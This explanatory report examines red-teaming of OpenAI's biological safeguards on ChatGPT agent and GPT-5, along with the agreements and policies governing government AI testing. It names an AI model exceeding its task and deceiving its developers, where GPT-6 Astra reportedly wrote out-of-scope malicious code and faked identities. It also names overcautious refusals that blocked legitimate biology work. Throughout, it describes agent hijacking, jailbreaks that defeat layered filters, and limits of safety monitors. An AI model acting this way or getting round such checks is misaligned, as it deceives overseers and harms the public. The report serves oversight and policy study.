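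The two problems can still overlap. OpenAI's biological threat model lists agent hijacking and account takeover among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. Someone planning to make a weapon could use another person's account to avoid being identified, and OpenAI might then ban the wrong person. The accounts of biologists in the planned trusted access programme would be particularly attractive targets because they would have looser filters. OpenAI does not say that CAISI's attack would have let anyone question the model as another user, so this connection remains theoretical.

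### Why CAISI needed two kinds of expertise

The team that attacked ChatGPT agent included specialists in conventional cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents. Cybersecurity specialists alone might have found the two software flaws and dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did. AI specialists alone might have hijacked the agent without realising that they could use software flaws to take control of the computer.

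In CAISI's attack, two flaws that looked harmless in ordinary software became serious once the attacker could also manipulate the model. This affects how developers should rate reported flaws. A company may reasonably give a flaw low priority if another protection stops attackers from using it, but that protection may fail some of the time if it depends on a model ignoring malicious instructions.

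OpenAI says that several outside cybersecurity organisations had already tested the product for prompt injections during development, concentrating on attacks that could steal data. It does not name them or say whether they also looked for conventional software flaws, so it is unclear whether they missed CAISI's attack or were never asked to look for anything like it.

CAISI also used ChatGPT agent to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI had rated the agent's cyber capabilities below its High threshold. In one OpenAI test, a simulated attack on a small online retailer's network, the agent failed both unaided and with a rough plan from OpenAI. CAISI's experience shows that a model that cannot complete an attack by itself may still be useful to experts. OpenAI does not say how much the agent contributed, so it may have saved the team only a little time.

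In a January 2026 notice, CAISI asked for case studies and advice on securing AI agents against risks such as hijacking (Federal Register, 2026). It planned to use the responses in its security evaluations and technical guidelines.

### Testing after release

CAISI attacked the product in the form that customers used, so its success rate of about 50% is better evidence of the danger to real users than OpenAI's tests of the model alone. OpenAI had switched off protections for UK AISI's biological work, but does not mention doing so for this test.

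However, the flaws were already in a product that people were using. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July and says it worked with CAISI that month, so users may have been exposed for up to two weeks before the repair. OpenAI doesn't say when the flaws were discovered or mention any real attack using them.

CAISI might have found the flaws before launch if they already existed and it had attacked a complete prototype. Its early access still helped after launch, because the team already understood the system when it began attacking the public version.

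## What other testers found, and how safeguards have held since

OpenAI also had private testers attack the biological safeguards on both products, and it published more figures for their work than for that of either government institute. Several testers got past individual layers. According to OpenAI, none matched UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5, which defeated every layer without making the answers worse.

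### Private tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI recruited 16 specialists from its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers. All had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had attacked the company's safeguards before. They used a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent through its web interface, with the trained refusals and an early version of the filters in place. Each tester chose a scoring guide based on OpenAI's threat model and tried to get the agent to provide as much of the information listed in the guide as possible.

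The testers sent in 179 submissions, OpenAI reports. They considered 110 of these unsafe. They thought the other 69 were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious about harmless biology. Only 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. (The match with the number of testers is presumably a coincidence.)

The gap between 110 and 16 shows how much the count depends on the threshold used. OpenAI has not published its threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers were too strict or the company too lenient. The success rate also cannot be calculated from these figures. The 16 conversations are about 9% of the 179 submitted, but the testers submitted only those they found noteworthy, and OpenAI does not say how many attempts they abandoned.

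FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

### The novice quiz

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, would help someone without biological training. After a trial run with experienced red-teamers, a contractor recruited people with backgrounds in other scientific and technical fields. They spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, one about producing abrin, a plant toxin, and one about producing anthrax. They used ChatGPT agent for one quiz and only search engines and similar resources for the other.

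| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI measured the difference with Cohen's d:

d = (average score with the agent − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores.

It tested whether d was greater than 0.6, its benchmark for a large effect. The results were not significant (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax), and OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect in this setting.

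That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not mean that the agent had no effect. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 23 points on the abrin quiz, so an effect size (d) of 0.6 would be a rise of about 14 points. The observed rise of 5.8 points gives a d of about 0.26. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 3 points to a gain of 15, so the agent could easily have provided a modest benefit.

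If the true effect had been exactly 0.6, OpenAI's test of whether it exceeded 0.6 would have come out significant only about 5% of the time. With this many participants, the effect would have needed to be about twice that size for OpenAI to have a good chance of a significant result. OpenAI's p-values imply that the opposite test, of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. That is fair evidence against a large effect but little evidence either way about a small one.

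OpenAI cites this study to justify its low rating for the risk that users could gradually piece together dangerous information, and it made the same argument for GPT-5. But a one-hour quiz is a poor model of a campaign lasting weeks or months. The study also had no group using a helpful-only version of the agent, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards kept scores low or the agent wasn't much help with these questions.

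UK AISI found that leading models clearly helped non-experts with a different task, writing a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that would mean about 34% of the model group did. UK AISI does not name the models or say what safeguards they had, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's. It suggests that whether a study finds an effect can depend on the task.

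### Private tests of GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI first asked people with doctorates, or studying for them, to compare gpt-5-thinking with o3 while trying to produce harmful conversations. They judged gpt-5-thinking the safer model 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. In a second campaign, testers worked with one model at a time and tried to get its responses to score as high as possible on ten scoring guides. The two models' scores were similar, though o3 often revealed slightly more.

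For a third campaign, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks in the API. About half had experience attacking its models, and the rest were chosen for their background in computational biology. They worked for ten days and shared discoveries in a chat channel so they could build on each other's ideas. In about 380 hours they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most reports included some prohibited content, but OpenAI judged that only three, or about one for every 127 hours of work, contained specific, actionable information of practical use for a biological weapon.

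OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor would have blocked all three. The wording suggests that OpenAI checked the conversations afterwards, although it also says that a prototype of the monitoring system was running during its biological campaigns. If the check came afterwards, it shows only that the monitor catches attacks that nobody had adapted to it, because testers couldn't see an answer blocked, change the attack and try again.

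FAR.AI spent 80 hours in one week attacking the model through the API. It found several partial weaknesses and a general-purpose technique that got past some of the safeguard layers and could have extracted some information, though OpenAI says using that technique would have triggered enforcement. FAR.AI found only one potential route past the whole system, and it substantially degraded the answers. OpenAI said it was working on some of these weaknesses and would strengthen the system after launch.

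OpenAI also used Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which people try to break AI models. Participants in its online arena made 28,367 attempts on the ten scoring guides and produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types of attack and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI decided that the other two did not contain prohibited content.

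The monitor caught all 58 genuine examples, but a sample of that size can't show that it would catch every one. A monitor that misses 5% of such answers would still catch 58 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.95^58 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, about 14 of all 277 would get through. OpenAI also says that the system blocked participants every four messages on average, which supports its claim that attackers would attract attention.

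Microsoft's red team tested the model across 18 kinds of harm, including help with biological and other weapons. More than 70 specialists took part, and automated tools generated almost a million hostile conversations. The team found the model highly resistant to simple, generic jailbreaks. Tailored attacks over several messages occasionally worked but took a lot of effort. OpenAI gives no separate result for biology.

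### What UK AISI added

Before GPT-5 launched, UK AISI found a jailbreak that defeated every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. OpenAI's private testers had not found one. UK AISI had also found seven universal attacks that carried over to ChatGPT agent, while FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in that system.

| Testers | Product | Published effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
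| 16 biosafety specialists | ChatGPT agent | 179 submissions; no hours | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | ChatGPT agent | Four rounds; no hours | Seven universal attacks |
| 19 biologists | GPT-5 | About 380 hours | 46 reports, three of practical use |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | 80 hours | Partial weaknesses; no high-quality end-to-end jailbreak |
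| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | No hours | Several model-level jailbreaks, one of which passed every layer |

It is tempting to read the table as a ranking with UK AISI at the top, but the teams did not compete on equal terms. UK AISI worked with OpenAI for about three months, and its hours may have far exceeded FAR.AI's. A short search can also fail through bad luck. Suppose a team like FAR.AI finds jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate. If it needs T hours on average to find a high-quality end-to-end jailbreak, its chance of finding none in 80 hours is

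e^(−80/T).

This chance is about 37% when T is 80 hours, and it falls to 5% only when T is about 27 hours. FAR.AI's result is therefore good evidence that such a jailbreak usually takes a capable team more than a day or so of work, but weak evidence that one would take hundreds of hours.

UK AISI also had in-depth access from OpenAI, while the 16 specialists attacked the agent through the ordinary interface and the biologists used the API. The specialists' and biologists' results are closer to what an outsider could achieve in the same time.

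Success also meant something different in each test. The biologists' three best reports had to contain information of practical use, Gray Swan counted high scores on a guide, and UK AISI looked for one method that worked across many requests. An attack might succeed by one standard and fail by another. The timing also favoured UK AISI in testing the agent, because it started on older safeguards that probably had more faults.

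The private tests still provided figures missing from UK AISI's published results. The Gray Swan figures show how rarely a large crowd succeeded, and the biologists' show how rarely a jailbreak produced anything useful. UK AISI kept testing the monitors after the easier attacks had stopped working, which made it better at finding rare failures that an average conceals.

### Public tests after launch

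Reports of successful attacks on OpenAI's models appeared soon after GPT-5's release, but most of the evidence concerned safeguards other than the biological ones. In August 2025 the security company NeuralTrust got GPT-5 to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, according to the OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025). Those instructions had nothing to do with biology, so they were not something OpenAI's biological filters were meant to block.

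Davies, of UK AISI, said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributed the gap to companies' investment in protecting particular subjects. The gap also explains how a model can look secure in a system card while people on social media jailbreak it within days.

A test by NBC News in October 2025, which used a jailbreak that was already public, was more relevant to the biological safeguards. Journalists tested four of OpenAI's models and obtained hundreds of answers that could help someone cause serious harm, according to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) lists explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents among the subjects.

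The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI ChatGPT Models Reportedly Jailbroken to Provide Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists the four models as o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, oss-20b and oss-120b. Their protections differed widely. OpenAI did not treat o4-mini as High capability in biology. The two oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without OpenAI's filters or account bans. UK AISI says that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and that the developer cannot patch copies people already have.

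GPT-5-mini is the most relevant of the four, because OpenAI had said that its biological filters covered all traffic for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The filters should have blocked any detailed biological answers GPT-5-mini gave through OpenAI's own service. But the database's summary describes the four models together, so it does not establish that GPT-5-mini gave such answers there. The four do not include the full gpt-5-thinking model, on which UK AISI found its end-to-end jailbreak.

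### A 40-fold rise in attack time

In December 2025 UK AISI published the first figures that allowed a comparison over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced prohibited answers, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

But the best protections had become much harder to break. Defeating the biological safeguards took ten minutes of expert time on one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

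UK AISI calls the two systems Model A and Model B. It does not say who developed them or whether one company made both, so the figure may have nothing to do with ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. It mentions work by both OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the improvements behind the trend, but this does not identify either system.

Davies said that some recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference between developers at roughly the same time. If UK AISI's Model A and Model B came from different companies, part of the 40-fold rise may reflect differences between those companies rather than progress over six months.

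The ten minutes also exclude the work of whoever first discovered the weakness in Model A, whereas the seven hours include inventing a new method. The ratio fairly describes what an attacker would have faced on the day of each test, but it exaggerates how much harder Model B was to break from scratch. Model B's seven hours could fall to ten minutes if somebody published the method and the developer failed to block it.

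The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate the real risk, because the tests did not measure whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The institute found little sign that greater capability alone makes models more resistant to attack. In data from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Developers' effort seemed to matter much more. This supports OpenAI's decision to build separate monitors, and means a later model will not necessarily be safer if the company puts less effort into protecting it.

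UK AISI argues that imperfect safeguards are still worthwhile because they make the most capable models hard to misuse, which gives governments and others time to prepare for when the same capability is cheap and widely available. That time may be short. UK AISI cites outside data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

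### Biological safeguards in 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an attack technique that worked on one of OpenAI's safeguards, GPT-5's input classifier. It reported that the technique produced universal jailbreaks against the classifier, and that these worked on biological misuse questions the team had not used in developing them. The classifier is only one layer of the safeguards, so this was not an end-to-end jailbreak. The technique also defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which suggests that the weakness was not unique to OpenAI's classifier.

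Another demonstration that year is described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article. Four of the institute's specialists used an automated attack on a chatbot, which refused at first but eventually gave detailed instructions for making anthrax. The New York Times withheld the chatbot's name for safety reasons, so the demonstration cannot be tied to a company. The article mentions no check on whether the instructions would have worked.

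OpenAI published less about its own biological safeguard tests in 2026 than in 2025. The final safeguards reportedly blocked the serious jailbreaks from the expert campaigns on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does not name the testers or give the number of hours, attempts or jailbreaks. One improvement was that some testers used scoring guides written by experts instead of relying entirely on OpenAI's.

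SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 over a week in April, with the biological filters switched off to study the model alone. The model consistently recognised high-risk requests and gave brief, general answers. But SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak it, and remained unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. It was particularly concerned about expert users, because the model might help them with sophisticated planning.

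In UK AISI's best-known 2026 result on an OpenAI product, an expert took six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking. This figure isn't directly comparable to the seven hours for Model B, because the two measure different safeguards, possibly on different companies' products. OpenAI uses the same two-filter design for biology and cybersecurity, but the filters screen for different content under different rules, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

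Counts of jailbreaks also don't measure the harm safeguards do when they block legitimate work. The 25 complaints that ChatGPT agent was too cautious came from a test, but The Next Web reported in 2026 that restrictions on Anthropic's Claude had blocked staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

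## The agreements behind the tests, and government testing since 2025

OpenAI had agreed to let CAISI and UK AISI test ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, though no American or British law required it to. Only the outlines of the agreements are public. Neither institute had any known power to delay a launch or make OpenAI fix a weakness, and both left it to OpenAI to report what they found.

In 2026, the US signed up more companies and set out a procedure for testing models before release, though companies can still decline to take part. The European Commission gained legal powers that year to evaluate models on its own initiative.

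### The American agreement

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would study with the companies how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute was thus planning, a year before GPT-5 came out, to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

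Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the companies' memoranda of understanding with the institute as not legally binding. Such memoranda usually record what two parties intend to do without creating duties a court would enforce. If Jackson is right, OpenAI could have withheld a model or ended the tests without breaking the law.

NIST had said the tests would build on President Biden's executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to his administration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the testing continued.

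NIST's announcement didn't define a "major" model, say how long before a launch the institute would receive one, or say whether the institute could have versions without safeguards. It also didn't mention confidentiality, who could publish the results, or what would happen if the institute found a serious problem just before a launch.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had received early access to gpt-5-thinking under a "newly signed, updated agreement". The new agreement allowed scientific collaboration and evaluations before and after deployment. The 2024 memorandum already covered all of this, so OpenAI's description does not show what changed. CAISI's early work on ChatGPT agent probably took place under the older memorandum, but OpenAI does not say when it signed the new agreement.

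CAISI later said it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST had described one of those priorities in September 2025, saying the president had told CAISI to help protect American companies from AI security risks, including "malicious cyber actors".

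### The British arrangement

The AI Security Institute calls its work with OpenAI and Anthropic "voluntary collaborations". It does not say what it promised in return for its access.

On 21 July 2025, four days after ChatGPT agent's release, OpenAI and the British government also signed a broad memorandum on AI cooperation. It included plans to share more technical information with UK AISI, and it too was not legally binding. UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards since May, so that work cannot have begun under this memorandum.

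| Term | CAISI and OpenAI | UK AISI and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Non-binding memorandum in 2024, updated by August 2025 | Voluntary |
| Access | Major new models before and after release | In-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards |
| Confidentiality | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |
| Right to publish findings | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |
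| Say in launch decisions | None announced | None announced |
| Power to require repairs | None announced; the institute offers feedback | None announced |

The missing terms matter most when the two sides disagree. For example, outsiders do not know whether UK AISI could have said publicly that the safeguards were too weak for launch, if it had thought so. OpenAI may have had a right to review the institutes' statements first, or even to veto them. Or the institutes may have been free to publish and chosen not to.

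### Whether the institutes could delay a launch

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, develops measurements and standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. When the British government founded UK AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not regulate companies. A regulator can usually order a company to stop selling a dangerous product, but nothing published about either institute suggests that it could order a company to withdraw an AI model.

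The launches are consistent with this. OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was still patching the jailbreak UK AISI had used to defeat every layer of safeguards. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had been unable to check the final version of the cybersecurity safeguards. UK AISI might have had a veto and decided not to use it, but OpenAI describes no such decision in either system card.

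The institutes still had some influence. OpenAI wanted their expertise and benefited from being able to tell customers that two governments had tested its products. UK AISI could have withdrawn its help if OpenAI had ignored its reports, but it had a reason not to, because it would have lost its access to the safeguards.

They could also have warned other parts of their governments, so ministers could have learned of a worrying result without the public being told. Neither government has said this happened.

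Persuasion seems to have worked well in getting OpenAI to fix faults. The company fixed many of those the institutes reported, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits their work on capability assessments and biological-misuse safeguards with "concrete improvements in our systems". A company has good reason to fix a fault when the repair is easy and the fault could embarrass it. A legal power to require repairs would matter more when a repair might delay an important launch, as may have been the case with the GPT-5 jailbreak.

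### What the institutes published before and after

The two institutes had been more open about earlier models. In November and December 2024 they published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, each within weeks of the model's release. The o1 report covered the model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development. The institutes described their tests and compared o1's results with those of other named models, so readers could examine the method as well as the conclusion.

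In the report on Claude, the American institute also wrote that in most cases publicly available jailbreaks got past the version of the safeguards it tested. The institute could therefore publish an unflattering result about a partner company and still keep working with that company.

Neither institute appears to have published a comparable report on the safeguards of ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. The AI Security Institute issued a short notice on 12 September 2025, and NIST issued one on 25 September. NIST said OpenAI and Anthropic had made "concrete security improvements" because of CAISI's work, but did not identify any. Both notices direct readers to the companies' posts.

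The comparison with 2024 is not entirely fair, because the earlier reports dealt mainly with capabilities, and a score on a biology test is of little use to someone trying to defeat a filter. In 2025 UK AISI spent months developing new attacks, some of which might still have worked when OpenAI published its post. That is a good reason to withhold details of the attacks, but it doesn't explain why the institutes gave no overall judgement of their own.

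CAISI has since published detailed evaluations of Chinese models. It can test publicly downloadable models without asking their developers, and it has no partnership with those developers to protect. It may also have political reasons to publish results that compare Chinese products unfavourably with American ones. The Associated Press reported, in a story published by América TeVé, that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of some AI systems.

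UK AISI still publishes a lot of research. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's roughly 100 employees had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. But the institute often withholds the names of the systems in its reports on safeguards, so outsiders cannot connect those results to ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

### The case for secrecy

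Publishing the details of an attack that OpenAI had already patched could still have endangered other companies' models, since some methods work on several products. Similarly, OpenAI says it published only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report because the full report contains "information potentially useful to attackers".

Confidentiality can also make a test better. A company that expected the press to report every weakness might give testers less information and access, and they would probably find fewer faults. A government report based on such limited access could be more open but also more misleading, because it might reassure people about safeguards that a better-informed team could break.

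Some tests may also draw on government secrets. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI as its chief global affairs officer, argues that federal experts should carry out highly technical reviews because they have access to classified systems. Both men were defending a leading role for government testers, which would usually involve some secrecy, and did not comment on how little the institutes published about the 2025 tests.

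### The case against secrecy

When the tested company writes the only detailed account, it chooses which findings to include and how to describe them. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the jailbreak that defeated all of GPT-5's safeguards, but it did not say when the fix was complete.

An invented example shows why it can be a mistake to take a company's silence as good news. Suppose government testers think that the safeguards are inadequate at 30 of every 100 launches, and the company mentions the objection in half of those cases. Readers would hear of no objection at 85 launches: the 70 where the testers were satisfied and 15 where they were not. They would be wrong to assume that the testers were satisfied in

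15 / 85 ≈ 18%

of those cases. If the testers always published their own verdict, the figure would be zero. The true proportions are unknown, but the error exists whenever a company sometimes leaves objections out.

Publication also allows other specialists to check the work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing results in the reports that accompany new models builds public trust by supporting safety claims with evidence, and lets outsiders examine the methods and learn from them. The paper notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes. This helps the institutes understand the tests, but other researchers still cannot check whether a test was too easy.

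The Associated Press compares AI testing with the US government's car crash tests, in which officials publish the results and set national standards. The comparison supports publishing results for named products, since buyers and competitors can then respond. It is a weaker argument for publishing test methods, because details of how testers got past an AI's safeguards could help others do the same, a risk that crash-test reports don't carry.

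Most of the criticism from named sources concerns the 2026 American testing framework, which the White House has kept private, rather than the 2025 biological tests. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the decision not to publish the framework. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objected that only participating companies would know the details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence.

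There is good reason to keep the text of an attack secret, and often the weakness that made it possible, but much less reason to withhold the terms of the agreements, the date of a repair or a tester's overall opinion. An attacker would learn little from knowing that UK AISI had retested a patch and found that it worked. If an attack still works, the institute could delay publication until the developer has fixed the weakness, as security researchers commonly do with software.

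### Biological tests in OpenAI's later system cards

By 2026 OpenAI was reporting government tests of its safeguards mainly in cybersecurity. The clearest example is the system card for GPT-5.5, released in April, where OpenAI says that CAISI tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities and UK AISI tested its cyber capabilities and cyber safeguards. OpenAI doesn't name a government tester for the biological safeguards, although outside experts may have included government testers.

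Unlike UK AISI's work in 2025, CAISI's biological work on GPT-5.5 examined whether the model could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical situations relevant to national security. CAISI worked with other parts of the US government and tested two versions, one close to the version OpenAI launched and another with reduced refusals. It found no sign of a "broad increase" in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

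This is a specific biological finding by CAISI, of a kind that OpenAI did not publish in 2025, but it is limited. A narrow improvement at one important step could matter even without a broad increase, and the comparison with GPT-5 does not show how dangerous GPT-5 already was. Because the scenarios involved experts, the finding also provides little evidence about help for novices, on whom OpenAI bases its High threshold. It concerns the model's capability, so it is not evidence that the safeguards work.

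The government findings Notebookcheck reported about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, were also about hacking. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, UK AISI saw the model write malicious code for a project outside its assigned task and create fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI kept the model's biological rating at High but put its cyber rating at Critical, the level above.

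OpenAI did test Astra against biological jailbreaks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by AI models trained as attackers. To see whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates, but it tested the model without the filters, and the test did not involve a government team trying to defeat the complete product.

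The change of emphasis probably reflects how quickly the models' hacking abilities grew. Governments may still be testing biological safeguards. UK AISI's attack on GPT-5's input classifier in February 2026 used biological questions, and an institute may do work that neither it nor the company reports. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gives less information about government testing of biological safeguards than the GPT-5 card did.

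### More agreements and a presidential order

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the word "may" suggests that each company decides whether to do so.

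Chris Fall, then CAISI's new director, said the agreements would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of safety rules. The change was smaller for OpenAI, which had been working with the centre since 2024.

President Trump went further on 2 June, when he signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directs agencies to set up a voluntary process with several steps, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* summarises:

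1. Agencies develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

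The process begins with cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might never qualify. ChatGPT agent might have been one such model, because OpenAI rated it High in biology but below High in cybersecurity. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* lists the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency (NSA) among the agencies responsible for the classified measurements, and none of these is mainly a biological agency.

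The review period is also short for the kind of work UK AISI did. UK AISI met with OpenAI roughly weekly for about three months, and thirty days would allow only about four such meetings. That may be enough time to measure what a model can do, but it leaves little time to fix a serious weakness and check the fix. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that an earlier draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days.

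The final order rules out mandatory licensing or government approval before release. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that decides whether new drugs can be sold in the US. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, defended the order as a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security.

The order makes access subject to rules on use and nondisclosure, and to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Neither institute has disclosed as much about the confidentiality terms of the 2025 tests. The order's quoted terms still do not make clear whether the government could publish a summary of its findings.

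The administration finished the detailed framework in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, which would leave researchers and American allies unsure how it worked. According to Forlini (2026), only the companies that chose to take part would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still private.

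Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either term. National security risks could include biological weapons, so the framework may be broader than the order's cyber measurements suggest. It excludes open models, although testing them before release could be especially valuable because the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

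### Proposals for stronger oversight

In July 2026, OpenAI's Lehane wrote that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI evaluating models over the long term. He wanted critical decisions about AI "to be made by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs". He also supported independent audits, incident reporting, security standards and protection for whistleblowers.

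This would suit OpenAI in some ways, because one federal testing system would be easier to deal with than separate reviews by many states. Lehane asked states not to run their own technical reviews, but he praised laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose risk assessments. He noted that Illinois also requires independent verification of key disclosures. Such verification could reduce selective reporting by companies. Lehane did not propose letting CAISI block a launch.

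In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work within it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see evidence that UK AISI may have lacked in 2025, such as a full safeguards report or records of how quickly bans took effect. The public will benefit more if the evaluators can publish their conclusions without the company's permission.

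Six technology companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document commits them to audits, third-party evaluations and internal controls on biological and other risks. The accord is voluntary, and the president described the approach as "self-policing". It adds a public promise to the existing system but gives government testers no power to enforce it.

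Meanwhile the American centre was becoming less independent of the White House. CNA relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, around April 2026 to help manage it. Under the planned move to the White House, the centre's senior officials would report to these two. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

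On 10 November, Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that would legally require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before releasing or substantially changing them. Such access currently depends on developers' consent. MeriTalk reports that the reviews would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before launch. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead with the launch.

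Under such a law, an end-to-end jailbreak like the one UK AISI found in GPT-5 could have delayed the release until OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. The reviewers would still have needed the time and skill to find it. The bill went to two House committees, and testing in the US remained voluntary.

### The European Union's powers

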